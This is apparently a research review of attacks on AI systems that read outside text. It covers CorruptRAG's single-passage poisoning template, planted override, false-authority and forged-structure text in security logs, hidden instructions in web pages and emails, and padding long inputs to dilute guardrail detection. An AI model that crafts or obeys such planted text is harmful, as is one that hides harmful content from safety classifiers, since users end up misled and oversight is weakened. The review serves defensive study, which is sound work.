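Yang and colleagues report a more consistent bias towards earlier texts, based mainly on tasks in which a model summarises several conflicting texts. They estimated how much each text contributed to the summary by measuring how much less probable the summary became without it. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised texts about different people or things with the same name, the first text accounted for 69% of the total contribution. With about three texts per question, an even split would have given each about a third.

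These findings may differ because the models and tasks differ. Order effects are also easy to disturb. When Zhang, Jiang and Lu added irrelevant material to the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's bias over all 500 scenarios fell from 42 points to 16. The reseller also has little control over the order of the passages unless the shop's software sorts them by rank and the planted review ranks first.

### Agreement with what the model learned

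A model may be less likely to use text that contradicts its training data. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) compared two tests in which GPT-4 Turbo had to find a statement in a long text. The model scored 68.2% in a test about San Francisco, where the statement clashed with what it had probably learned, and 93.7% in a test set in a fictional place. The statements also differed, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

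In that test, the model's prior knowledge made it miss what was in the text. Relying on prior knowledge would help against a planted passage, but its influence is often too weak. In one published example of CorruptRAG, an attack that combines several of the cues above, a planted passage led GPT-4o-mini to answer that Brazil hosted and won the first World Cup. Most of the model's training data on the subject presumably named Uruguay.

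### CorruptRAG

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that PoisonedRAG outnumbers genuine passages by planting five per question, which takes more work and is easier to notice. They pursued the same goal with one planted passage per question.

The attacker has no more access than in the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, but does know the correct answer. This is a realistic assumption, since anyone can put the question to the system before the attack. The planted passage for question $q$ has three parts:

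$$p = q \oplus p^{adv} \oplus p^{state}$$

The attacker's passage begins with the question, as in PoisonedRAG, so that the search retrieves it. The part $p^{adv}$ names the correct answer and presents it as an outdated error found in many sources. The part $p^{state}$ presents the false answer as confirmed by more recent information. The passage contains no instructions to the model.

CorruptRAG has two variants. CorruptRAG-AS fills in a fixed template, so the result reads like a series of separate statements. In CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the last two parts as connected prose of about 30 words. The attacker then checks whether this text alone produces the false answer and, if it doesn't, tries again, up to five times. Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed CorruptRAG-AK to affect related questions too, but they report success rates for the original questions.

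The experiments used 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five retrieved passages per question and four answering models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Every attack planted one passage per question. The table gives the range of success rates across the four models.

| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text optimised only for retrieval | 2–6% | 1–4% | 6–10% |
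| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 67–85% | 78–95% | 64–87% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89–97% | 84–98% | 85–94% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85–95% | 89–97% | 86–96% |

The search retrieved at least 89% of the planted passages in every row, so most of the differences between rows come from how the models used those passages. PoisonedRAG's passage only asserts the false answer. CorruptRAG's passage also disputes the correct answer, which raised the attack's success rate from 69% to at least 95% with GPT-4o-mini on NQ.

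In further tests on NQ, moving the question from the start of the passage to the end lowered CorruptRAG-AS's success rate from 97% to 78%, although the search found the passage just as often. This fits the earlier finding that a page does better if it opens by stating the question it answers. Asserting the false answer before discrediting the correct one lowered the rate from 97% to 88%.

Deleting any one of the four words that marked an answer as old, new, right or wrong left the rate between 91% and 94%. The attack evidently doesn't depend on a particular keyword, such as one that marks information as the latest. But each test removed only one word, and the rest of the passage still conveyed much the same message.

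### Why outnumbering the planted passage may not help

A model that followed the majority would be safe from a single planted passage whenever it also received two or more genuine ones. To test this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues added five passages containing the correct answer to each question and raised the number of retrieved passages to ten. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to between 1% and 17%, depending on the dataset, while CorruptRAG's two variants still succeeded 72% to 81% of the time.

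One likely reason is that the CorruptRAG text explains the disagreement in advance. If a review claims that a recall was withdrawn but old notices are still circulating, every recall notice the model reads is consistent with the review, so more copies don't refute it. Refuting it would take a passage that addresses the claim directly, such as a dated statement from the maker that the recall remains in force.

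Extra genuine passages can still help by keeping the planted one out of the top results. In Zhang, Xin and colleagues' medium expansion of the NQ collection, CorruptRAG-AS succeeded only 14% of the time, because the search retrieved very few of its passages. The shop's extra notices are therefore more useful if they outrank the planted review than if they appear beside it.

The attack also causes problems for defences that count passages. A filter that looks for groups of suspiciously similar texts would not find a group, because the attacker plants only one text. A system could instead get a separate answer from each passage and take a vote. This would stop the planted passage from discrediting the others and limit it to one vote, but with one recall notice and one planted review, the vote would be tied.

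The operator also can't rely on the model to resolve the conflict by telling it to think harder about its sources. *ConflictScore* (2026) contains a prompt that tells a model to reconsider a disputed answer by weighing the quality, recency and credibility of the sources rather than simply agreeing with the majority. This is good advice against repeated falsehoods, but it could backfire against CorruptRAG, because the planted passage claims to be the most recent source and in effect tells the model to overrule the majority.

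### Whether stronger models do better

Some results suggest that larger models handle conflicting passages better. In one study, GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record and was unaffected by passage order, which no small model managed. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered 24.8% of questions correctly when conflicting evidence required several steps of inference, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 44.3% correctly.

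Reasoning may also reduce sensitivity to order. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) asked Claude 3 Sonnet to find contradictions between documents and measured how much its performance varied with their position. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced the difference from 18.8 points to 0.7. This makes a conflict easier to detect, but the model still has to decide which passage is right.

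Other results show no steady improvement from older to newer models. GPT-5.4 identified the better source every time but then largely ignored that source's record. Qwen3.8-27B ignored the record completely, as did the older Qwen3.5-27B. In the CorruptRAG tests, GPT-4 Turbo was at least as vulnerable as GPT-3.5 Turbo in most cases, though all four models tested are now old.

Yang and colleagues also tested models' resistance to misinformation with about 1,000 questions. For scientific claims, they had GPT-5 write false evidence in the style of the genuine research, including citations of supposed experiments. Across all questions, GPT-5 answered 61.5% correctly, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%. If the false evidence looks as good as the genuine evidence, the context may not reveal which is genuine, and even a model that reads better would have to rely on prior knowledge.

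Zhang, Jiang and Lu ran the Qwen and InternVL models without extended reasoning and the commercial models with their providers' settings, but reasoning can't explain all the differences they found between models. The prompt also made a large difference. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of a better track record on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26, and presenting them as a structured record with a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The same changes made almost no difference to the effect of track record on Qwen3.5-9B.

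Using cues more consistently does not necessarily make a model harder to deceive. GPT-6 Sol almost always chose the passage describing the later event, so an attacker who can invent the date can more easily predict the model's response.

### Trusting or distrusting the context

Developers could try to make a model more sceptical of everything it retrieves, but the model would then also reject some of the genuine information that retrieval is meant to provide. A simple calculation shows why such scepticism is hard to justify on average.

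Consider only the questions on which a passage contradicts what the model learned. Let $r$ be the share on which the passage is right and $m$ the share on which the model's prior knowledge is right. If the model follows the passage a fraction $t$ of the time, whether or not the passage is right, its accuracy is

$$A = t\,r + (1-t)\,m$$

Accuracy rises with $t$ whenever $r$ is larger than $m$. Suppose there are 1,000 such questions, with the passage right on 900 and prior knowledge right on 80. A model that always follows the passage gets 900 right, and one that follows it half the time gets 490. If an attacker poisons ten of the 900, the first model still gets 890 right, although it gives the attacker's answer on all ten poisoned questions. A developer who looks only at average accuracy would barely notice the attack and would have no reason to make the model rely less on passages.

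Distrust would not help in the kettle example, because if the model disregards both the notice and the review, the customer still learns nothing about the handle.

A model could also decline to choose. Schuster and colleagues showed models two contradictory tables without sources and added an option for questions that can't be answered, which was the sensible choice here. Eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%, and the highest probability was 59%, from Qwen2.5-32B. Even a refusal would partly serve the reseller, because it wouldn't mention the recall. The customer would be safer with an answer that reports both the recall and the claim that the maker has withdrawn it.

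A more promising approach is to trust some passages more than others. When Zhang, Jiang and Lu added a record that the scenario described as trusted verification, all eight models in the table followed it at least 96% of the time. The shop knows which passages are its own notices and which are customer reviews, and could tell the model. The protection would depend on whether the reseller can write something that the model treats as the shop's mark of trust.

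## What planted text does to summaries

When a customer asks whether the Alder 2 is safe, a false answer contains at least one claim that somebody can check. The shop's monthly summary doesn't have to answer any particular question, so it can leave out the recall without saying anything false. The model selects what to include from hundreds of reviews and notices, and how firmly to word any doubt.

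An omission like this gives staff nothing to dispute, and a program that checks each summary sentence against the source documents would find no error. The reseller also doesn't have to invent a convincing inspection report.

Instructions planted in a document can distort its summary more visibly. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) describes some that make the model return a fixed refusal, an unrelated sentence or a link to another site, all of which staff would probably notice. Others tell the model to describe the document as outdated and of little use. Used against a recall notice, such an instruction would produce a summary that mentions the recall but gives staff a reason to ignore it.

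### Facts lost before the model reads the text

A summary can also omit a fact because other software has already removed it. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, studied Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, which most AI applications convert to text before the model reads them. Some converters take only the main body of a Word document. One of Li's test files is a manual whose footer states a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. Those converters drop the footer, although anyone who opens the manual can see it.

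In October 2026, Li uploaded the manual to four chat assistants ten times each and asked for a summary. Gemini omitted the limit every time and Claude six times, while ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot never did.

Li then tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 without the assistants' own software. Each model received the converted text and a question about the maximum pressure. In all ten trials, all three replied that the text didn't state one. When the text included the limit, they gave it every time. A better model therefore can't repair this kind of loss, but an application can by going back to the original file, as Claude's chat assistant did in the four trials in which it wasn't misled.

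Whoever writes a manual can choose where to put the limit, but the reseller can't choose where things go in the recall notice. The shop could still lose part of a genuine notice in this way, for example if the maker listed the affected serial numbers in a footer. Li found footers in 56% of 1,000 ordinary Word documents, so they are too common to be a warning sign.

### Summaries of summaries

A month of 150,000 tokens may be too much for one request, so suppose the shop splits it into 15 batches of 10,000 tokens. The model writes a short summary of each batch and then combines the 15 summaries into one. If $x_i$ is the text of batch $i$, the two steps are

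$$s_i=f(x_i),\qquad R=g(s_1,\ldots,s_{15})$$

Here $s_i$ is the summary of one batch and $R$ is the final summary. The second step works only from the batch summaries. If the recall notice is in the first batch and $s_1$ doesn't mention it, the second step has no text from which to restore it. Information theory has a general rule for this, the data processing inequality:

$$I(F;R)\le I(F;s_1,\ldots,s_{15})$$

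$I(F;R)$ measures how much information the final summary $R$ contains about a fact $F$, such as whether there has been a recall. The final summary can't contain more information about $F$ than the batch summaries do, unless the model has another source for it.

Suppose each of the two steps keeps the recall 95% of the time when nobody attacks, so the recall reaches the final summary about 90% of the time. If planted reviews in the first batch make the first step keep it only 30% of the time, it reaches the final summary about 29% of the time. A perfect second step would raise that only to 30%.

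Splitting the text also gives some protection. Reviews in the other 14 batches can't affect how the model summarises the first batch, so the reseller has to get planted text into the same batch as the recall notice. If the shop sorts its documents by date, the reseller may be able to do this just by posting on the day of the recall.

Planted claims in other batches can still reach the second step, and they may look more reliable by then. A customer's claim that the maker has withdrawn the recall could become a plain statement in a batch summary, with no sign that it came from a review.

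Other summarisers keep one running summary and update it with each new batch. A recall in the first batch then has to survive 14 updates. If each update has a 95% chance of keeping it, the recall has only a 49% chance of surviving them all, and every later batch gives the reseller another chance to push it out. In either design, the shop could copy its own notices directly into the last step.

### Planted text in security logs

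In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested summaries of security logs, where planted text appears right beside the evidence it is meant to hide. Visitors choose some of the text that a server logs, so a single request from an intruder can both attack the server and plant text for a model that later reads the log.

The researchers generated artificial logs with 120 malicious and 80 harmless entries for each test condition. They added planted text to one field of every malicious entry and had GPT-4o-mini process the entries one at a time. They tried four kinds of planted text:

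- An override command tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions.
- False authority poses as a message from the security team that declares the entry harmless.
- Forged structure imitates the end of the log entry and adds an invented verdict.
- A disguised command starts with a label that makes it look like encoded data.

They compared an undefended model with three defences. The first put each field inside labelled tags and warned the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two kept these labels. One also used a program to remove suspicious phrases, and the other limited the model's output to fixed options.

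In the classification task, an attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign. In the recommendation task, it succeeded if the model advised no action or discouraged staff from escalating. A summary counted as distorted if it omitted the attack, accepted the planted instruction or gave a harmless verdict that the log contradicted. Disguised commands never worked. The success rates for the other three were:

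| Task | Planted text | No defence | Labelled fields | Phrase removal | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Override command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Classification | Override command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
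| Recommendation | Override command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Forged structure distorted 96% of the undefended summaries, but Pandey and Bhujang counted none with an explicit "benign" label. Software that checked only for that label would have missed them all. However, the one distorted summary they print describes the entry as "classified as benign", so they probably counted only labels in a set format.

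The study gives no results for malicious entries without planted text, so ordinary omissions could account for part of the 96%. The tests with disguised commands are a reasonable substitute for that comparison. The commands had no effect in any condition, and none of the summaries counted as distorted, which suggests that the model rarely omits an attack on its own.

Forged structure worked far better on summaries than on classifications, while false authority worked better on undefended classifications. Override commands flipped no classifications. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that safety training targets the familiar wording of these commands.

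The defences helped unevenly. Labelling the fields cut the success rate of false-authority attacks from 68% to 15% in classification, but only from 49% to 44% in summaries. Constraining the output left 38% of summaries open to forged structure, because the planted text could still lead the model to choose the wrong option from the fixed set. Removing suspicious phrases brought this down to 27%, though the 11-point drop is not much larger than the uncertainty of 7 to 9 points in each figure. Removing the phrases also made override commands more successful in summaries, for no obvious reason.

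Each summary in this study covered a single log entry that the attacker had partly written. The reseller can't write inside the recall notice, and the monthly summary covers hundreds of other documents, so the 96% probably overstates the danger to the shop. But if the shop marks its own notices with a special heading, a reseller who learns the heading can copy it into a review.

GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and results of this kind date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang found this when they built a simulated model from earlier research. It predicted that override commands would flip 92% of undefended classifications, but the commands flipped none.

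*LogJack* (2026) tested newer models on planted commands in cloud logs. In the test's active mode, Llama 3.3 70B ran the commands word for word in 86% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The test didn't measure whether models left events out of summaries, which a model can do even when it refuses to run a command.

### Hidden text in web pages

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) hid instructions in web pages where visitors wouldn't see them. They made 141 pages, including news articles, product listings and reviews, each in a clean and an altered version. In each altered version, they hid the instructions in one of eight places, chosen at random. They then gave the model the page's source code and visible text and asked for a one-paragraph summary.

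The researchers read the summaries themselves and judged that the hidden instruction had influenced Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 41 of 140 altered pages (29%) and Google's Gemma 9B on 22 (16%). All but two of these successes used page descriptions in the source code, code comments or fully transparent text, and the other two used a script element. The instruction never worked in the remaining four hiding places, which were undisplayed blocks, image descriptions, labels for screen readers and encoded attributes.

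In Verma and Yadav's printed example, the hidden instruction was to write the summary in the voice of a pirate. The model did so but still described the same customer reviews. This proves that the hidden text reached the model and changed its output, but a change of voice is much easier to notice than a missing recall and does less harm.

Newer assistants also pick up hidden text. In another of Li's tests, a Word report contained an invisible sentence that falsely claimed a security certification but gave no instruction. Gemini, Claude and Copilot were misled in all ten trials, and ChatGPT in none.

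### Comparing attacked summaries with clean ones

Verma and Yadav also compared the summaries of clean and altered pages with two automatic metrics. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts and scores the overlap from 0 to 1. SBERT compares the two summaries as vectors, as the search step does with a question and a passage. ROUGE-L scores averaged 0.30 for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma, and SBERT scores averaged about 0.70 for both.

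Verma and Yadav treat these low scores as evidence of substantial distortion. But the hidden instructions failed on most pages, and Llama's and Gemma's summaries were about equally similar to the clean ones, although almost twice as many attacks succeeded against Llama. A model can also word two summaries of the same clean page quite differently. Without a score for such pairs, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the planted text.

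Similarity scores are also bad at detecting omissions. Suppose a clean summary has 100 words, including a 12-word sentence about the recall. If the attacked summary is identical but lacks that sentence, its ROUGE-L score is 0.94. Two clean summaries worded differently could score 0.3 when compared with each other.

A better method is to list the key facts in the clean input before the test and check which of them each summary states. The coverage of a summary $S$ is

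$$C(S)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,z_k(S)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $z_k(S)$ is 1 if the summary states fact $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the importance of that fact. The harm to coverage is the average for summaries of the clean input minus the average for summaries of the attacked input.

If the month has 20 equally weighted facts, a summary that loses only the recall still has a coverage of 0.95. The shop should therefore also measure the omission of its most important fact separately:

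$$\Delta_{\text{omit}}=\Pr(\text{recall missing}\mid\text{planted text})-\Pr(\text{recall missing}\mid\text{clean input})$$

Estimating both probabilities requires repeated runs, because a model can produce a different summary each time. If the recall is missing from 5 of 100 clean summaries and 40 of 100 attacked ones, the planted text has raised the omission rate by 35 percentage points, give or take about 10. A third set of summaries, made with ordinary reviews of the same total length in place of the planted ones, would show how much of the increase comes from the extra text alone.

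A summary can also keep a fact but weaken it, for instance by saying that "some customers have mentioned a recall". Scorers can record whether each key fact is stated, weakened, missing or contradicted. Pandey and Bhujang combine such outcomes in a single rate, so we don't know how many of the distorted summaries left out the attack altogether.

If a model does the scoring, planted text could mislead it too. Li gave the judging model each assistant's response, along with the correct reading of the file and the attacker's reading. With these, the judge doesn't need the file itself, so planted text can reach it only through the response.

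### AI overviews of search results

Search engines now summarise their results in a short answer that cites a few pages and leaves out the rest. Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, studied this selection using shopping queries. For each query, the model received 7 to 10 results, each with a web address, a title and a short extract. In most tests it only had to name the three most relevant, so any result that gained a place displaced another.

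Smirnov first repeated 90 queries under seven conditions, such as reordered results or a reworded prompt. For 48 queries, the model chose the same result every time. Some of this consistency is probably justified, since a model should keep choosing the result that best fits the query, but Smirnov argues that most of the results were relevant.

To exploit these preferences, Smirnov trained a small model to rewrite one result's extract so that the overview would select it. This failed when the rewriter saw only that extract and succeeded when it also saw the competing ones, so an extract evidently needs to look better than its rivals. Making the extract longer also helped, and Smirnov had to penalise length to stop the rewriter from relying on it.

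The training worked against GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano, but not against GPT-5-mini. In further tests, GPT-5-mini relied more on the web address, which a rewriter can't change, than on the extract. This could protect a warning on a well-known site, although the training may also have failed against GPT-5-mini because of its own limits.

Smirnov then tried three ways to get harmful or irrelevant text into the overview. When the text was in the extract to be rewritten, the rewriter dropped it. When it was in the result's title, the overview didn't select that result. The attack worked only when the text was in a competitor's extract. The rewriter copied it from there, and the overview then cited the rewritten result.

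That success involved a single query about watch straps and an absurd claim about using them to tie people up. The attack also worked on the rewriter before it reached the overview. A shop that used such a rewriter to improve its product descriptions might copy a false claim that a competitor had planted.

A false claim has also reached real search answers. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC journalist Germain reports that OpenAI's and Google's AI tools told users he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. He points out in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that someone who finds such a boast on his own website can see that he may be biased. An AI answer can repeat the boast without that context. But presumably nobody had published a rival claim about hot dogs, so the planted text had no genuine text to overcome.

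### Email summaries and "summarise" buttons

Anyone who knows an email address can send text to its owner's assistant. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025), published by the AI vulnerability programme 0DIN, describes how a researcher hid an instruction in an email as invisible text. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini to summarise the email, Gemini added a false warning that the recipient's password had been compromised, with a phone number to call. Google said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025).

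*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, describes a similar weakness in Microsoft Copilot. Permiso tested three ways to summarise the same kind of email. When the email was short and the planted instruction obvious, Copilot detected the instruction and refused to summarise the email. When the email was longer and more natural, Outlook's summary button sometimes ignored the instruction and sometimes let parts of it through. The Copilot chat panel in Outlook was usually more cautious, while Copilot in Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and add the attacker's text at the end.

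Surrounding a planted instruction with ordinary text therefore seems to have made it harder to detect. The three interfaces also differed, so testing one doesn't show that another is safe, even when both have the same product name.

Permiso reported the problem on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days and finished distributing its fix on 11 March. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), lists no known exploitation as of 16 March.

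Criminals have since tried the technique. On 7 October 2026, the security company Barracuda reported finding phishing emails with hidden instructions that could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Barracuda didn't state how widespread the campaign was, and the article doesn't say how many assistants followed the instructions.

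These email cases all add something to a summary. Attacks that remove something may be rarer, but they are also less likely to be discovered, because the recipient would have to read the original message to notice the omission.

Ordinary companies have also been trying to influence assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, many of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking such a button opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in, telling it to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

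The instruction arrives as part of the user's own request, so treating outside documents as untrusted gives a model no basis for rejecting it. It could then affect later summaries of other pages. Microsoft observed attempts but did not measure their results, and notes that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

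An attacker may not need to hide text to falsify a summary. 三村 (2026), in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, a Japanese security news report, describes a test by the security company Forcepoint with six conditions and 60 runs. A forged email thread put false amounts and times into AI summaries without any hidden text or instructions to the model. Because the recipient could see all of the text, a program that strips invisible text from emails would have had nothing to remove.

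## What added text does to classifiers

The shop's marketplace classifier labels each listing "permitted" or "recalled goods". Suppose a reseller lists an Alder 2 kettle whose serial number is in the recalled range. The listing gives the number in a 40-word paragraph among several thousand words of care instructions and delivery terms, and only that paragraph matters for the label. A summary could at least mention it in passing, but a classifier can only assign the whole listing one label or the other.

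### How averaging hides a short passage

Imagine a simple classifier that gives every token a score, positive if it suggests recalled goods and negative if it doesn't, and then averages the scores. It labels the listing "recalled goods" if the average is above zero. If $m$ of the listing's $n$ tokens are decisive and score $h$ each, and the rest score $b$, the average is

$$\bar{s}=b+\frac{m}{n}(h-b)$$

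Suppose 50 decisive tokens score 5 each and all the others score −0.1. In a listing of 500 tokens, the average is 0.41 and the classifier catches the kettle. At 2,550 tokens the average reaches zero, and in any longer listing the classifier misses the kettle, although the decisive paragraph hasn't changed.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this effect at Google DeepMind. They worked with probes, which are small classifiers that read a larger model's internal activations while it processes a text. They trained the probes on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long inputs made up mostly of program code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The results depended heavily on how a probe combined the scores of individual tokens:

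| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by attention | 88% | 0% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 3% | 1% |
| Highest single-token scores | 0% | 44% |

Taking the highest scores prevents dilution, but a long harmless input will often contain a token that scores high by chance. Averaging scores over windows of ten tokens before taking the highest smooths out these peaks. Training on long inputs also worked. An attention-weighted probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much.

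*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports a similar advantage in detecting unsupported statements in long answers. In all six test conditions, detectors that took each feature's highest value across the whole answer did better than detectors that read the model's state at one fixed position.

Kramár and colleagues also asked ordinary language models to label the same inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks and 9% of the short ones, so length didn't seem to hurt its accuracy. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks and 11% of the short ones. A shop that labels thousands of listings a day has good reason to choose a cheap model, but if it tests only short listings, it may not notice how much worse the model does on long ones.

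### Guardrails on long inputs

*LongGuard* tests this problem in guardrails in more detail. The researchers took texts already labelled safe or unsafe from 17 published test sets. They discarded any Wikipedia passage that one of several guardrails flagged, then surrounded each labelled text with passages from the rest until the whole input had between 256 and 32,768 words. This gave them 30,400 inputs.

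The main measure was the detection rate (usually called recall), the share of unsafe inputs that a guardrail labels unsafe. On average, the detection rate fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768. The share of safe inputs that the guardrails labelled safe fell by only about one percentage point.

Adding filler lengthens the input and reduces the unsafe text's share of it. To separate these effects, the researchers repeated the unsafe text until it was as long as the padded input. The detection rate then fell only from 85% to 68%. Length therefore seems to account for about 18 points of the original drop, and dilution for most of the remaining 33. This comparison may understate the effect of length, because each copy gives the guardrail another chance to detect the unsafe text.

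The type of filler mattered less than its amount. The detection rate of six guardrails still fell by 33 to 41 points when conversations, program code or Chinese text replaced English Wikipedia as filler. Filler on a related topic did slightly less harm than random filler, the reverse of what happens with hard distractors in question answering. This is probably because related but harmless text doesn't offer a rival answer, and may even make a guardrail more likely to answer "unsafe". Guardrails detected unsafe text better at the start or end of the input than in the middle, by up to 31 points for users' prompts.

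The researchers count 15 guardrails, but these are 13 models, two of which they tested in both a strict and a loose mode. The averages of 76% and 25% use the strict mode for those two. Detection rates for seven of the models varied widely:

| Guardrail | 256 words | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
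| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64% | 17% | 22% | 25% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78% | 37% | 14% | 17% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Both Nemotron models in the table improved slightly at the longest lengths, and LlamaGuard4 rose by a third of a point, although *LongGuard* describes the decline as monotonic. Performance on short text was a poor predictor of performance on long text. WildGuard did better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words but detected almost nothing at 32,768.

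In some of these failures, the guardrail didn't produce a readable label. At the longest length, this happened with 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuardV3's. The researchers counted each unreadable output as a wrong answer, but an operator could instead send any document without a valid label to staff.

### From attention to label

To find out why detection fell, the researchers measured attention in six guardrails at the last token of the input, where the model produces its label. The attention mass on the unsafe text, averaged over all heads and layers, was 3 to 5 times smaller at 32,768 words than at 256, while the filler's share rose. When they repeated the unsafe text instead of adding filler, the unsafe text's share of attention rose.

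They then compared the scores that the model gave to the two possible labels:

$$g=\ell(\text{unsafe})-\ell(\text{safe})$$

The guardrail outputs "unsafe" when $g$ is above zero. If "safe" and "unsafe" were the only possible outputs, softmax would give "unsafe" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-g})$. If $g$ fell from 3 to 1, that probability would drop from 95% to 73%, but the label would stay the same. If $g$ then fell to −1, the probability would drop to 27% and the label would change to "safe". A classifier can therefore seem unaffected by the first few pages of filler, then give the wrong label when more is added.

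In all six guardrails, $g$ shrank as the filler grew. After the researchers controlled for length, attention still correlated with $g$ (0.65), and $g$ with the detection rate (0.83). The researchers accept that correlations alone don't prove that lost attention caused the missed detections, so they also intervened directly.

In one experiment, they hid the filler, leaving only the unsafe text and the guardrail's fixed template visible. For inputs of 8,192 words or more, this raised detection from 48% to 70%. When they left an equal amount of filler visible instead of the unsafe text, "unsafe" labels fell to 24%, so shortening the input doesn't help if it removes the unsafe text. But 24% is surprisingly high for inputs with nothing unsafe visible. Hiding text may have disturbed the models in other ways, as it seems to have done in the earlier experiments with invisible filler.

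In another experiment, they multiplied attention to the unsafe text by eight in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured it. This raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads made almost no difference, which shows that attention in the selected heads affects the label. However, the gain was less than a third of that from hiding the filler, so these heads explain only part of the failure.

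### Two repairs that need no retraining

*LongGuard* proposes two remedies. The first, chunked detection, splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each one separately and labels the whole input unsafe if any piece is unsafe. The classifier then reads a decisive paragraph alongside at most a few hundred other words. The shop could do this with any classifier, including a hosted one.

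Attention-head sharpening leaves the input whole and changes the softmax temperature $\tau$ in 1% to 10% of the heads, again those that favour the unsafe text. Dividing their attention scores by $\tau=0.5$ doubles the differences between them. If a word of unsafe text scored 2 higher than a word of filler before sharpening, it would go from getting about 7 times as much attention to about 55 times as much. Sharpening requires access to the model's internals, so it works only with open models.

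For both methods, the researchers chose the settings in advance based on the input's length and whether the text came from a user or a model. If the ordinary check had already labelled the input unsafe, they kept that label. The table gives averages for six guardrails. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Ordinary check | Chunks | Sharpened heads |
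|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all lengths | 65 | 82 | 76 |
| F1 at 32,768 words, best single setting | 40 | 78 | 56 |
| False alarms, all lengths | 17% | 29% | 22% |
| Text processed at 32,768 words | 1× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

Across five test sets, chunking raised the main scores by an average of 22 points, and sharpening raised them by 13. The guardrails that had performed worst on long inputs gained the most. Chunking improved NemotronGuardV3 by 40 points but had no effect on PolyGuard.

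Sharpening worked here, but a lower temperature made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less accurate in the test by Gao and colleagues. The results probably differ because that test changed the whole model rather than selected heads. Too much sharpening can still hurt performance, as when a temperature of 0.1 in 10% of the heads lowered F1 on the shortest inputs below that of the ordinary check. Ghaffari and colleagues warn that a low temperature makes attention more sensitive to noise and can fix it on text that only resembles the right passage.

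### How false alarms add up

Every additional chunk is another chance to flag something harmless. If each harmless chunk has a probability $p$ of causing a false alarm and the chunks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $N$ chunks is

$$P=1-(1-p)^N$$

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, a harmless document of 32 chunks has a 27.5% chance of being labelled unsafe. To keep the false-positive rate for the whole document at 1%, the rate per chunk would have to be about 0.03%, or one in 3,200.

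If the shop received 1,000 listings of this length and ten offered recalled goods, staff would get about 272 false alarms and at most ten real ones. They might soon start to approve flagged listings without reading them, which would undo the benefit of catching more kettles.

The measured rates in *LongGuard* also grow with the number of chunks, though not as the formula would predict from the rate for a single chunk:

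| Chunks of 512 words | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
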